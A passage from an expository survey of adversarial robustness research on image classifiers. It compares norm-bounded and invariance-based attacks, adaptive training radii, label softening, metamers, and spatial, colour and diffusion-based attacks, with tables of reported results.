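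| Training | Under ordinary attack (ℓ∞, 0.3) | Agreement with people on hand-made digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary, then relabelled digits | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then relabelled digits | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on the relabelled digits after adversarial training undid much of the earlier robustness, but doing both kinds of training at once kept most of it. The scores fluctuated during training, and after 923 rounds the combined method scored 87% under ordinary attack and 76% for agreement with people. Both figures are close to the best in their columns, but they may be optimistic if Rauter and colleagues used the test scores to choose this stopping point.

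They also calculate which network a defender should prefer. If a fraction ψ of the attacks are invariance-based and the rest are ordinary ones, a network's overall accuracy is

ψ × (agreement with people) + (1 − ψ) × (accuracy under ordinary attack).

The network trained on both kinds together performs best when ψ is between 0.43 and 0.90. Below that range, where fewer attacks are invariance-based, the adversarially trained network performs better. Above it, where more attacks are invariance-based, the ordinary network does.

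No method in the table agreed with people more often than the ordinary network, which did so 80% of the time. The experiment used only 500 relabelled digits, all from one attack algorithm, so it cannot show whether more data would help. The approach also depends on images close to a class boundary. The MNIST attack finds them by comparing pixels, which Tramèr and colleagues consider meaningful only for simple datasets like MNIST.

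### A separate radius for each image

A single radius is too large for some images and too small for others. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) therefore gives each training image its own radius. The paper describes the ideal radius as the largest at which the ball contains no image of a different class. This is almost the definition of ε\*(x), which nobody can compute.

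In practice, their method uses the model's predictions to set the radius for each image. After about ten passes through the data with a common radius, it attacks each image and increases that image's radius if the prediction stays the same, or decreases it if the prediction changes. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar idea, setting the radius to the length of the shortest perturbation that fools the model.

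Both methods measure the distance to the model's decision boundary, not to the human one. With the classifier sign(x₂), no attack smaller than 1 changes the answer, so the radius would grow to about 1 for every correctly classified input, twice the distance at which people change their label. A model that already ignores content would therefore get larger radii and more training to ignore it. Where a model is too sensitive, the radius would stay small even if people would keep the same label over a much greater distance.

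These methods are easy to apply because they need no information about the oracle, but without that information they cannot correct a model's misplaced boundaries between classes. They also do not reliably improve ordinary robustness. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) notes that MMA training did no better than standard adversarial training against AutoAttack.

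### Softer labels near class boundaries

One can also change the labels inside the ball instead of shrinking it. In adversarial training, an attacked image inherits the label of the clean image it came from. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2022) treat these inherited labels as partly wrong, because the attack has changed how likely each class is. They use this to explain why robust overfitting happens and why it depends on the radius. In robust overfitting, a network's robustness keeps improving on training images while getting worse on test images.

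The simplest correction makes a label less certain the more an image is perturbed. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) analyzes two inputs that are exactly ε apart and belong to different classes. Each lies in the other's ε-ball, so no classifier can be robust on both. If the labels soften quickly enough with distance, training can still produce the right answer on both clean inputs. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) also ties the label to the size of the perturbation, but learns how soft each label should be by attacking validation images.

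A label that depends only on distance can't reflect whether a perturbation changed content or style. In the two-feature example, moving x₁ by 0.6 changes the oracle label and moving x₂ by 0.6 does not, but both inputs would receive the same softened label. For the first input, that label would still favour the wrong class unless the softening were extreme, and for the second it would be less certain than it should be.

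Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, try to make that distinction. They want a model to keep its prediction when a perturbation within the ball leaves the oracle's label unchanged, and to follow the oracle when the label changes. They target an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where they judge that some attacked images still look like the original class and others partly resemble a new one. With standard adversarial training, raising the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced a network's accuracy on clean images from 81% to 65%.

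Since labelling images during training would cost too much, their method uses two substitutes for the oracle. Up to a radius of 12/255 it trains in the usual way. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of step:

1. It builds an attack that must fool the network while keeping the image similar to the original according to LPIPS, a measure that compares images by a network's internal responses instead of their pixels. The network must keep its original answer on the result.
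2. It builds an unrestricted attack within the norm limit. The network's target is a weighted average of its prediction on the clean image and its prediction on a version attacked at least as strongly. If the stronger attack makes a frog look like a deer to the network, the target moves part of the way towards "deer".

The table gives results for one network design on CIFAR-10, all under the same strong attack. AWP is the best earlier method in the comparison.

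| Training | Clean images | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 80.5% | 50.1% | 19.7% |
| Full method | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% |
| Without LPIPS and softened targets | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% |

The two substitutes raise clean accuracy by three points and lower robust accuracy at 16/255 by about two. If some images have changed class at that radius, a better model should score lower there. But a more fragile model would also score lower, and Addepalli and colleagues did not ask people to label the images, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

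The paper provides some indirect evidence. In its examples, attacks change what low-contrast images seem to depict at smaller radii than for high-contrast images. Its method's advantage over AWP is also greater on high-contrast test images, where the original label is more likely to hold. Contrast could therefore serve as a rough, model-independent guide to ε\*(x), although it would first need checking against human labels.

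The second substitute is circular because it uses the network's own prediction as a stand-in for what people see. This is reasonable only if the network already uses roughly the same features as people. If a model relied on x₂, a strong attack would reverse x₂ and change the model's answer, and the softened target would treat this as a partial change of class. Nothing in the procedure would draw attention to x₁. *Soften to Defend* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem, because it also lets the network refine its own training labels.

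In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further away than necessary in certain directions, which lowers accuracy on clean images. Their method, *Helper-Based Adversarial Training*, adds extra examples with deliberately wrong labels to pull the boundary back. This improved accuracy notably without reducing robustness. The method uses no human judgments, so "excessive" means a larger margin than robustness and accuracy on the dataset require, not one that extends past the point where people would label the image differently.

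Better scores after relabelling do not show that the new labels are closer to what people see. *NoiLIn* (2021) replaces some training labels at random and increases the share once robust overfitting sets in. This also reduces the overfitting. Random labels contain no information about the oracle, so at least part of the benefit of softer labels may come from reducing memorisation of the training data.

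## Whether norm-robust models are more or less invariant overall

On MNIST, training against norm-bounded perturbations made networks more likely to keep the same prediction when the digit changed, perhaps because they came to rely on overly-robust features. Other experiments seem to show the opposite, with robust networks treating fewer dissimilar images as the same than ordinary networks do. Some of these studies look for images that get the same final class, others for images that produce the same activity inside the network, and most set no limit on how far apart the images may be.

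### Content that a classifier throws away

A classifier reduces thousands of pixel values to a few class scores, so many images must share the same scores. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied what information the scores leave out. They built networks in which every layer is reversible and the output has as many numbers as the input. The first few numbers, z_s, are the class scores (10 for MNIST, 1,000 for ImageNet), and the rest, z_n, are not used for classification.

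They took z_s from one image, A, and z_n from another, B, and ran the network F in reverse:

x_met = F⁻¹(z_s of A, z_n of B).

The resulting image gets exactly A's score for every class but looks like B, so z_s does not hold everything that determines the label. The ImageNet network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, so it was not an unusually poor classifier. A ResNet-152, which is not reversible, failed in the same way when the team searched for such images by gradient descent.

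Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It rewards a network for putting enough information into z_s to predict the label, but doesn't penalise it for leaving label information in z_n. On MNIST, a separate classifier that received only z_n predicted the digit better than the original classifier did.

Their remedy is to train the network against this separate "nuisance classifier":

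min over the network, max over the nuisance classifier: (loss from z_s) − (loss from z_n).

The nuisance classifier learns to predict the label from z_n, while the network learns to prevent this and still classify correctly from z_s. A further loss term pushes z_n towards a simple random distribution. After this training, exchanging z_n changed a digit's style but not which digit it was.

They also tested the method on digits with an added clue, a single pixel whose position indicated the class. Without the clue, the reversible network's error rate was 57% after ordinary training and 35% after the new training. When the clue was a background texture that they later shuffled, the rates were 74% and 60%. The new training therefore helped, but the network still relied heavily on the clues.

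None of these networks was trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations. The experiments therefore show that ordinary networks discard content, but not whether norm-robust networks discard more or less of it.

### Matching internal representations

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ordinary ResNet-50 networks with ones that they had adversarially trained in the ℓ2 norm. They looked at the representation R(x), the activations in the layer just before the class scores. Starting from an image x₁, they searched for a change δ that would give it the representation of an unrelated image x₂:

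minimise ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂.

With an ordinary network, the search succeeded and the result still looked almost exactly like x₁, whereas with a robust network the result looked like x₂. When the size of δ was also limited, the robust network's representation stayed far from the target until the limit was much larger than the training budget. Robust networks therefore seem to give similar representations mainly to images that look alike.

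The paper supports this with example images and distance curves, but it doesn't measure how often images of different classes share a representation. A gradient search can also miss matches.

A network must give two images the same class if their representations are identical, but it can also do so when they differ. A ResNet-50 computes each of its 1,000 ImageNet scores as a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers in its representation, so the representation can change along at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any score. A change of content could therefore alter a robust network's representation without changing the predicted class.

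In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked people to assign model metamers to one of 16 categories. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activations as a real one at a chosen layer. The team made each metamer by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the activations matched.

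Metamers from the last layers of ordinary networks were almost unrecognisable. Those from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise, though still harder than real photographs. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not make metamers easier to recognise.

However, more robust models did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision models, robustness and metamer recognisability had a rank correlation of 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between models with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two variants of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet one's metamers were much more recognisable than the other's. Some aspect of adversarial training seems to make metamers more recognisable, but robust accuracy is a poor predictor of how much.

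### Keeping the class while changing the picture

Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method from *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025), looks for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image but activate a chosen network output, such as "cup", about as strongly. It can measure this difference in pixels or in the activations of a middle or deep layer. An evolutionary search proposes the images through a generator trained on natural pictures.

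When the search maximised pixel distance for a robust ResNet-50, it produced images at an ℓ2 distance of about 271 from their references, roughly twice the distance between two typical ImageNet pictures. These images only loosely preserved the output's activation, which fell by 34% on average.

Twenty-five people saw such images for 50 milliseconds each and chose among 12 categories. They recognised images from an ℓ2-robust network more often than images from an ordinary one, whichever layer the search had used. If an image is recognisable, the network was invariant to changes of style, such as lighting or pose, that left the content the same. By this measure, more of the robust network's invariances were harmless.

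The robust network's advantage shrank with depth. Its images became harder to recognise as the search moved from pixels to deeper layers, while the ordinary network's deep-layer images were its easiest. A simpler test, in which people classified the images that most strongly activate the robust network's outputs, would have missed this decline, because they classified those images about as well as real photographs. The decline may be specific to ℓ2 training, because images from an ℓ∞-robust network stayed recognisable at every depth, although only other networks judged those images.

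*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that moves step by step from one real photograph towards another of a different class. At each step, the algorithm removes the part of the move that lies along the gradient of the loss, so the network's confidence in the original class hardly changes. A small correction then restores any confidence lost. In one example, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept classifying the picture as a goose with high confidence while the picture turned into a Scottish terrier.

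They ran the algorithm on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S. They also measured the models' confidence across triangles of blended images, where each triangle's corners were the original photograph and two of the algorithm's final images.

| | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, robust | DeiT-S, ordinary | DeiT-S, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ distance from end point to target photograph | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
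| Confidence in the original class on the original photograph | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Average confidence in that class across the triangle | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Share of the triangle within 0.1 of the original confidence | 51% | 79% | 67% | 43% |

The robust networks do better in the first row, because they did not stay confident as close to a photograph of another class as the standard networks did. In the remaining rows, the robust ResNet-50 kept its answer over more of the region between the photographs. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes under-sensitivity worse, but it reduced the transformer's under-sensitivity on most of their triangle measures.

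The triangles are also hard to interpret. The team sampled 66 evenly spaced blends in each, and in 45 of them the original photograph makes up less than half of the mixture. The robust ResNet-50 must therefore have stayed confident on many blends that were mostly other pictures. But nobody asked people to label these superimposed images, and many may have no clear label.

### When every model fails

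Borji's 2026 attack, which must change an image by at least a minimum distance without changing the network's prediction, was no less effective against robust networks. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept its original prediction on every attacked image, as did an undefended network. Across a handful of defences, the correlation between robust accuracy and resistance to this attack was about −0.02.

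That correlation contains little information, because the attack succeeded on nearly every image for all the models. Success is also easy, because a classifier has only ten possible answers for an enormous number of images, so some very different image, such as a photograph of a different cat, will almost always get the same answer as the original. The comparison of defences doesn't report whether people can still recognise the attacked images, which is what matters. Those from the robust network may have been easier to recognise than those from the undefended one.

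For the undefended network, Borji estimated recognisability mainly with other networks. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, recognised 24% of the most heavily altered images, against about 49% for the second CIFAR-10 classifier. The five people in the pilot made 12 judgements, of which one (8%) was correct and ten were "cannot tell". The second classifier probably overestimates how many of these images people can recognise. The pilot answers also suggest that most of the images have the oracle label ⊥ rather than a new class.

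### How large a region the network assigns to a class

Instead of comparing pairs of images, Salvatore and colleagues counted the dimensions of the whole set to which a network assigns a class with a probability above 0.9. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the sampled images in one direction. Three directions with equal variance give 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, since one direction dominates.

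This ratio gave the CIFAR-10 figures of about 3,060 dimensions for an ordinary network, 250 for the most robust one and 10 for real images of a class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500, about 150 and about 20. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, with more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for real images of a class.

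The 90% probability threshold makes the comparison uneven. Ordinary networks often assign at least 95% probability to the correct class when they classify a test image correctly, but robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70%. Typical real images therefore meet the threshold for an ordinary network but not for a robust one. With a lower threshold, the search could stop sooner, and the samples would keep more of the variation in their starting noise. Part of the drop from 3,060 to 250 may therefore reflect the robust network's lower confidence.

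Robust networks confidently assign fewer meaningless images to a class, which still agrees in direction with the findings on metamers. But the samples all began as noise, so they provide little evidence about how the networks respond to small changes of content in real pictures.

### How both findings can be true

Of the studies in the table, only the MNIST experiments by Tramèr and colleagues both limited the images to a norm ball and required that people see a new class in them.

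| Study | What stays the same | Distance from the starting image | Robust compared with ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobsen and colleagues, 2018 | All class scores | Any | Not compared |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Representation before the scores | Any, or limited | Matched images look more alike |
| Feather and colleagues | Activations at one layer | Any | Images easier to recognise |
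| Tausani and colleagues | Roughly, one class output | As large as possible | Images easier to recognise |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Confidence in one class | Any | Depends on measure and design |
| Salvatore and colleagues | Confidence above 0.9 | Any, from noise | Fewer dimensions |
| Borji, 2026 | Final class | Above a minimum | No difference |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Final class | Within a norm ball | Ignore changed digits more often |

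Jacobsen and colleagues observe that, without a distance limit, one image can be an adversarial example of both kinds, depending on which original it is compared with. For example, faint noise might make a network classify a photograph of a dog as a goose. The label should not have changed from the one for the clean photograph. The noisy image also now has the same label as photographs of geese, even though its content is different. This observation explains much of the disagreement.

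Norm training teaches the network to keep calling these noisy dog pictures dogs, so it reduces the number of dog pictures that the network treats as geese. Searches without a distance limit find many such images in ordinary networks, so they largely measure ordinary robustness again. In the goose example, for instance, the end points for an ordinary ResNet-50 lie only about 0.05 from the target photograph in the ℓ∞ norm, which makes them ordinary adversarial examples of the target.

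The small changes of content on MNIST are different because they start from a real digit and create a new one nearby, where norm training trains the network to keep the old label. A model can improve in one respect and get worse in the other, as the three-pixel toy images show. People label these images by the sign of x₁. In real images, x₁ is 0.4 or −0.4 and x₃ is always 0. The classifier sign(x₁ + 4x₃) and an invented one that outputs +1 whenever x₁ is above −0.2 are both right on every real image.

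| | sign(x₁ + 4x₃) | +1 if x₁ > −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 | 0% | 100% |
| Disagreement with people when x₁ and x₃ range evenly from −1 to 1 | 44% | 10% |
| Answer when only x₁ changes, from 0.4 to −0.1 | −1 (correct) | +1 (wrong) |

The classifier with the threshold at −0.2 is more robust than the fragile classifier and disagrees with people on far fewer images overall. However, its label stays the same under a change of content that changes the fragile classifier's label.

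The fragile classifier follows this change only if nobody interferes with the third pixel. If an attacker also raises x₃ by 0.1, the sum becomes −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3 and the classifier wrongly answers +1. The MNIST attack adds no such interference, because it builds the new digit without using any network. Its results show that ordinary networks follow plain changes of content more often than robust ones do. They probably would not if an attacker changed the digit and then added a little noise to restore the old answer.

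## Large changes of style that leave the label intact

A norm ball leaves out many changes that preserve the label. If a photographer takes one step to the left, or waits until dusk, the new picture shows the same object but may be far from the old one in pixel distance.

### How far ordinary changes move the pixels

If a 32-by-32 greyscale image has columns that alternate between white (1) and black (0), shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel turns every white column black and every black column white. People would still see the same stripes, but all 1,024 pixel values change by 1, so the ℓ2 distance is √1024 = 32, the largest possible for an image of this size.

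If we add 0.1 to each of the 3,072 values in a colour image of the same size, and none of them goes above 1, the picture looks slightly brighter. The ℓ∞ distance from the original is 0.1, or about 25/255, and the ℓ2 distance is 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5.

A change of hue can move an image further. Turning a pure red square (1, 0, 0) pure green (0, 1, 0) changes two of the three values at every pixel by 1, which gives an ℓ2 distance of √2048 ≈ 45. The table compares these distances with the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 and 0.5.

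| Change | ℓ∞ | Times the budget | ℓ2 | Times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes shifted by one pixel | 1 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Colour image brightened by 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Red square turned green | 1 | 32 | 45 | 91 |

The stripes are an extreme case, because a shift gives each pixel its neighbour's value and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. But even if neighbours typically differed by only 0.05, shifting a colour image of this size would give an ℓ2 distance of about 2.8, more than five times the budget.

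An ℓ2 budget of 5.5 would be large enough to include the brighter picture, but Sharif and colleagues had already attacked CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of about that size, and people often misclassified the results.

### Searching for the worst change of style

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) attacked networks by rotating each image by up to 30 degrees and shifting it horizontally and vertically by up to about 10% of its width. Because the attack has only three parameters, they could test a grid of 31 angles and 25 shifts, or 775 combinations. They counted an image as a failure if the network misclassified it under any combination. The accuracy of ordinary networks fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

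Following the gradient, the standard method inside a norm ball, worked badly here. It left the CIFAR-10 network with 63% accuracy, while trying ten random combinations of angle and shift left it with 20%. The loss has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, and a gradient search gets stuck on them. A test that relies on gradients can therefore greatly overstate robustness to changes of style.

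These scores are for networks from 2017, and training removed much of the weakness. For each training image, Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random transformations and trained on the one with the highest loss. Combining this training with a vote over several randomly transformed copies of each test image raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Another remedy is to build rotational symmetry into the network. In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) found that networks whose internal activity rotates along with the image are much less vulnerable to geometric attacks.

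In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) converted each image to hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful a pixel is) and value (its brightness). They shifted the hue of all pixels by one random amount and the saturation by another, and left the value alone. They tried up to 1,000 shifts per image, starting with small changes of saturation so that the result would look natural. An ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. A single random change of hue was enough to fool the network on more than 14% of the images. Training on colour-shifted images raised the accuracy under attack to 69.1%.

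Later attacks recolour different parts of a picture differently. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) takes realistic colours for each kind of object from a library, then adjusts them using a substitute network's gradients.

Texture attacks change an object's surface but keep its outline. Geirhos and colleagues gave a cat the skin of an elephant using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another. Borji cites this image in arguing that convolutional networks depend more on texture, whereas people rely heavily on shape. He suggests this is partly because far more pixels belong to an object's surface than to its boundary. Because the surface covers so many pixels, changing its texture is also a large change in pixel distance. *Natural Color Fool* describes one attack method that hides a perturbation by making a traffic sign look rusty.

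The newest family uses diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested three such attacks:

- DiffAttack (DA) changes the latent code from which the diffusion model produces the picture. It uses the model's attention maps to keep the layout the same.
- AdvPP draws images from a product of two probability distributions. One favours images that the classifier assigns to a wrong label, and the other favours images with the same meaning as the original.
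- ACA searches along a low-dimensional surface in the diffusion model's latent space.

The target was a ResNet-50 that had been the most robust network of its kind on *RobustBench* at the ImageNet budget of 4/255. On 2,966 photographs that it classified correctly, DiffAttack succeeded on 45%, ACA on 43% and AdvPP on 8%. *Natural Color Fool*, which changes only colours, succeeded on 92%. So a network can resist small changes to every pixel and still fail on most recoloured photographs.

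### Whether norm robustness carries over

Engstrom and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks that they had adversarially trained in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 98.7% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
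| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 80.2% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, training against norm-bounded perturbations made shifts far more damaging. On CIFAR-10 it made little difference, and the trained network's lower scores for single changes partly reflect its lower accuracy on unaltered images. Colour changes gave a similar result in Hosseini and Poovendran's test, where the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, almost as far as the ordinary network's.

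*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) used random rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction instead of the worst rotation in a range. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the predictions of networks trained with larger ℓ∞ budgets changed more often when the image was rotated. The table gives accuracies for one network design on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | Random rotation |
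|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| Ordinary, with rotated images | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial, with rotated images | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| Rotated images, then both in gradual steps | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

Adversarial training alone hardly affected accuracy on rotated images (34% against 33%). The conflict appears when one network has to learn both kinds of robustness. Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered norm robustness by 12 points and accuracy on unaltered images by about 25 points. Training for one and then the other didn't work either, because the network lost what it had learned first. Increasing the rotation range and the ℓ∞ budget together in steps recovered some of the lost performance.

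The largest comparison, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), tested 706 robust models. It fitted straight lines to predict a model's robustness to a new attack from its robustness to the norm attack used in its training. The fit was good (an R² above 0.7, where 1 is perfect) when the new attack was also norm-bounded, with a larger budget or a different norm. For ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models under StAdv, an attack that warps the picture by smoothly moving its pixels, R² was close to 0, so norm robustness did not predict resistance to warping among these models.

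Colour was an exception. Norm robustness predicted robustness to ReColor, which changes all pixels of the same colour in the same way. The prediction was good probably because the benchmark lets ReColor move colours only slightly, so the altered image stays fairly close to the original in pixel distance. Hosseini and Poovendran allowed any hue, and their attack defeated the norm-robust network. Norm robustness may therefore protect against *small* changes of style in general but fail on larger ones of the same kind. However, the correlation compares robust models only with each other, so it doesn't measure how much they gain over ordinary models.

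Robustness to StAdv or ReColor also transfers poorly to ℓ∞ attacks. A network trained against StAdv scored 0.1% under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, and one trained against ReColor scored 8.5%. Li and colleagues also extrapolated their trend to a hypothetical CIFAR-10 model with perfect ℓ∞ robustness. It would average only 52% on six other attacks, two of which are norm-bounded, assuming that the trend continues far beyond any existing model.

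Li and colleagues also applied norm attacks to pictures whose style had already been changed. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 30 points lower in artificial fog and 32 points lower with altered contrast. On ImageNet, a ten-point gain in ordinary robust accuracy went with a gain of only about one point on foggy pictures. However, they credit adversarial training with raising ordinary accuracy on corrupted images.

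Other benchmarks also show that protection against one kind of change does not reliably predict protection against another. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) covers 32 attacks of five types on 100 ImageNet classes. Training against elastic deformation, which warps the picture, transferred poorly to other types and sometimes reduced robustness to them. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) designed four new attacks and found that existing defences gave little protection against them. In *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024) expanded the set to eighteen.

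*MultiRobustBench* (Dai et al., 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst attack. That result depends on the maximum strength chosen for each attack, and people may also find some of the images at those strengths hard to recognize.

### Why the two kinds of robustness can conflict

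*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, in a simple task, a model can hardly be robust both to small changes to every value and to shifts of the input. Each input is a grid of numbers. One number, x₀, is strong evidence for the class, and each of the others is very weak evidence. A model that relies on x₀ withstands small changes to every value, but an attacker who shifts the grid can move x₀ to a place where the model doesn't use it. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction allow 49 places. A model can avoid this problem by ignoring all 49 and adding up the weak evidence elsewhere, but then a tiny change to every value reverses the sign of the sum.

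In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) studied linear classifiers whose output doesn't change when the image shifts and wraps around at the edges. Such a classifier must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the image's average brightness.

A made-up example shows how invariance to shifts can make a classifier easier to attack. Suppose each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a grey background (0.5) and a one-pixel dot that is white (1) in one class and black (0) in the other. If the dot is always in the same place, a classifier that uses only that pixel withstands ℓ2 changes of almost 0.5. A classifier that weights all pixels equally is invariant to shifts of the dot, but it relies on average brightness, which differs by only 1/1,024 between the classes. An attacker can reverse its answer by changing every pixel by about 0.0005,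 an ℓ2 distance of 0.016, which is about 1/32 of the distance needed against the first classifier.

Kamath and colleagues prove a limit for a related task in which shifts do not move the strong feature. If that feature indicates the correct class with probability p, no model can score above p on both randomly shifted inputs and inputs under ℓ∞ attack. The conflict is limited because a model that uses only the strong feature scores p on both, so if p is 0.9, a model can still reach 90% on each.

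These proofs concern artificial tasks and simple models. They explain how a conflict can arise, but its size for photographs depends on which features are available. The gradual training used by Kamath and colleagues suggests that at least part of the loss comes from the training method.

### What real attackers are free to do

Changes outside the norm ball matter for security partly because attackers don't have to stay inside it. Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by the inputs they are allowed to submit to a system.

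| The attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | No compelling case found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | A compromising photograph of a particular person, altered to pass a social network's filter |
| Any input that looks genuine | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition while guards watch |
| Any input that delivers the required content | Spam sent as an image, or malware that still works |
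| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Someone who posts a compromising photograph can crop, recolour or tilt it freely as long as the victim stays recognisable, and someone who illegally streams a boxing match has similar freedom. These edits are changes of style in the causal sense. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so there may be no original to measure the distance from.

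Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers often benefit from being inconspicuous, because a fainter change is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But an attacker who fails with a faint change can try a more obvious one or start from another picture. Borji adds that when a system processes millions of images, nobody checks each one, so a visible change often carries little risk.

Researchers often motivate norm-bounded attacks with the example of a stop sign altered slightly to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Knocking it over removes the content, so better robustness to changes of style wouldn't help either, and the car needs some other way to cope with a missing sign.

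They describe their examples as sketches, not full security analyses. Their conclusion about norm balls requires only that the attackers in these examples can make changes well outside the ball.

### When a change of style alters the content

A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so whether rotation counts as a change of style depends on the angle and the set of labels. Engstrom and colleagues avoided this case by stopping at 30 degrees, but Kamath and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by up to 180 degrees. They measured how often a network's answer stayed the same, so a network that correctly called an upside-down 6 a 9 would score lower. About a fifth of MNIST digits are 6s or 9s. An upside-down ship is still a ship, so the CIFAR-10 results don't have this problem.

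Rotating or shifting a picture can also push part of the object out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues repeated their experiment with a black border around each image, so that nothing was lost. The worst combination of rotation and shift still reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to about 7% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, so missing content doesn't explain the failures.

None of the ten CIFAR-10 classes depends on colour, so Hosseini and Poovendran had good reason to treat hue as style there. They relied on evidence that people name objects by shape more than by colour, and on their own judgement that the objects stayed recognisable. In a dataset of fruit or birds, however, a new hue could change the correct label from lemon to lime, or from one species to another. Colour would then be part of the content, and a network that ignored it would misclassify some images.

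Checking whether an attack preserves the label requires people. Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers on unrestricted attacks (those without a norm limit) had not evaluated the quality of their images or had used only automated measures. They propose that an unrestricted adversarial example must meet three conditions:

1. People give the altered image the same label as the original.
2. The model gives it a different label.
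3. People rate it as no more modified than unaltered images, within a small tolerance.

They tested the third condition by having 346 participants each rate 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). An attack passed if the average ratings of real and altered images differed by at most 0.2. The table also includes two more colour attacks: SemAdv, which is Hosseini and Poovendran's method, and cAdv, which misuses a network that colours black-and-white pictures.

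| Attack | Changes | Fooled the network | Rating, altered | Rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Generative | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Generative | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Generative | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

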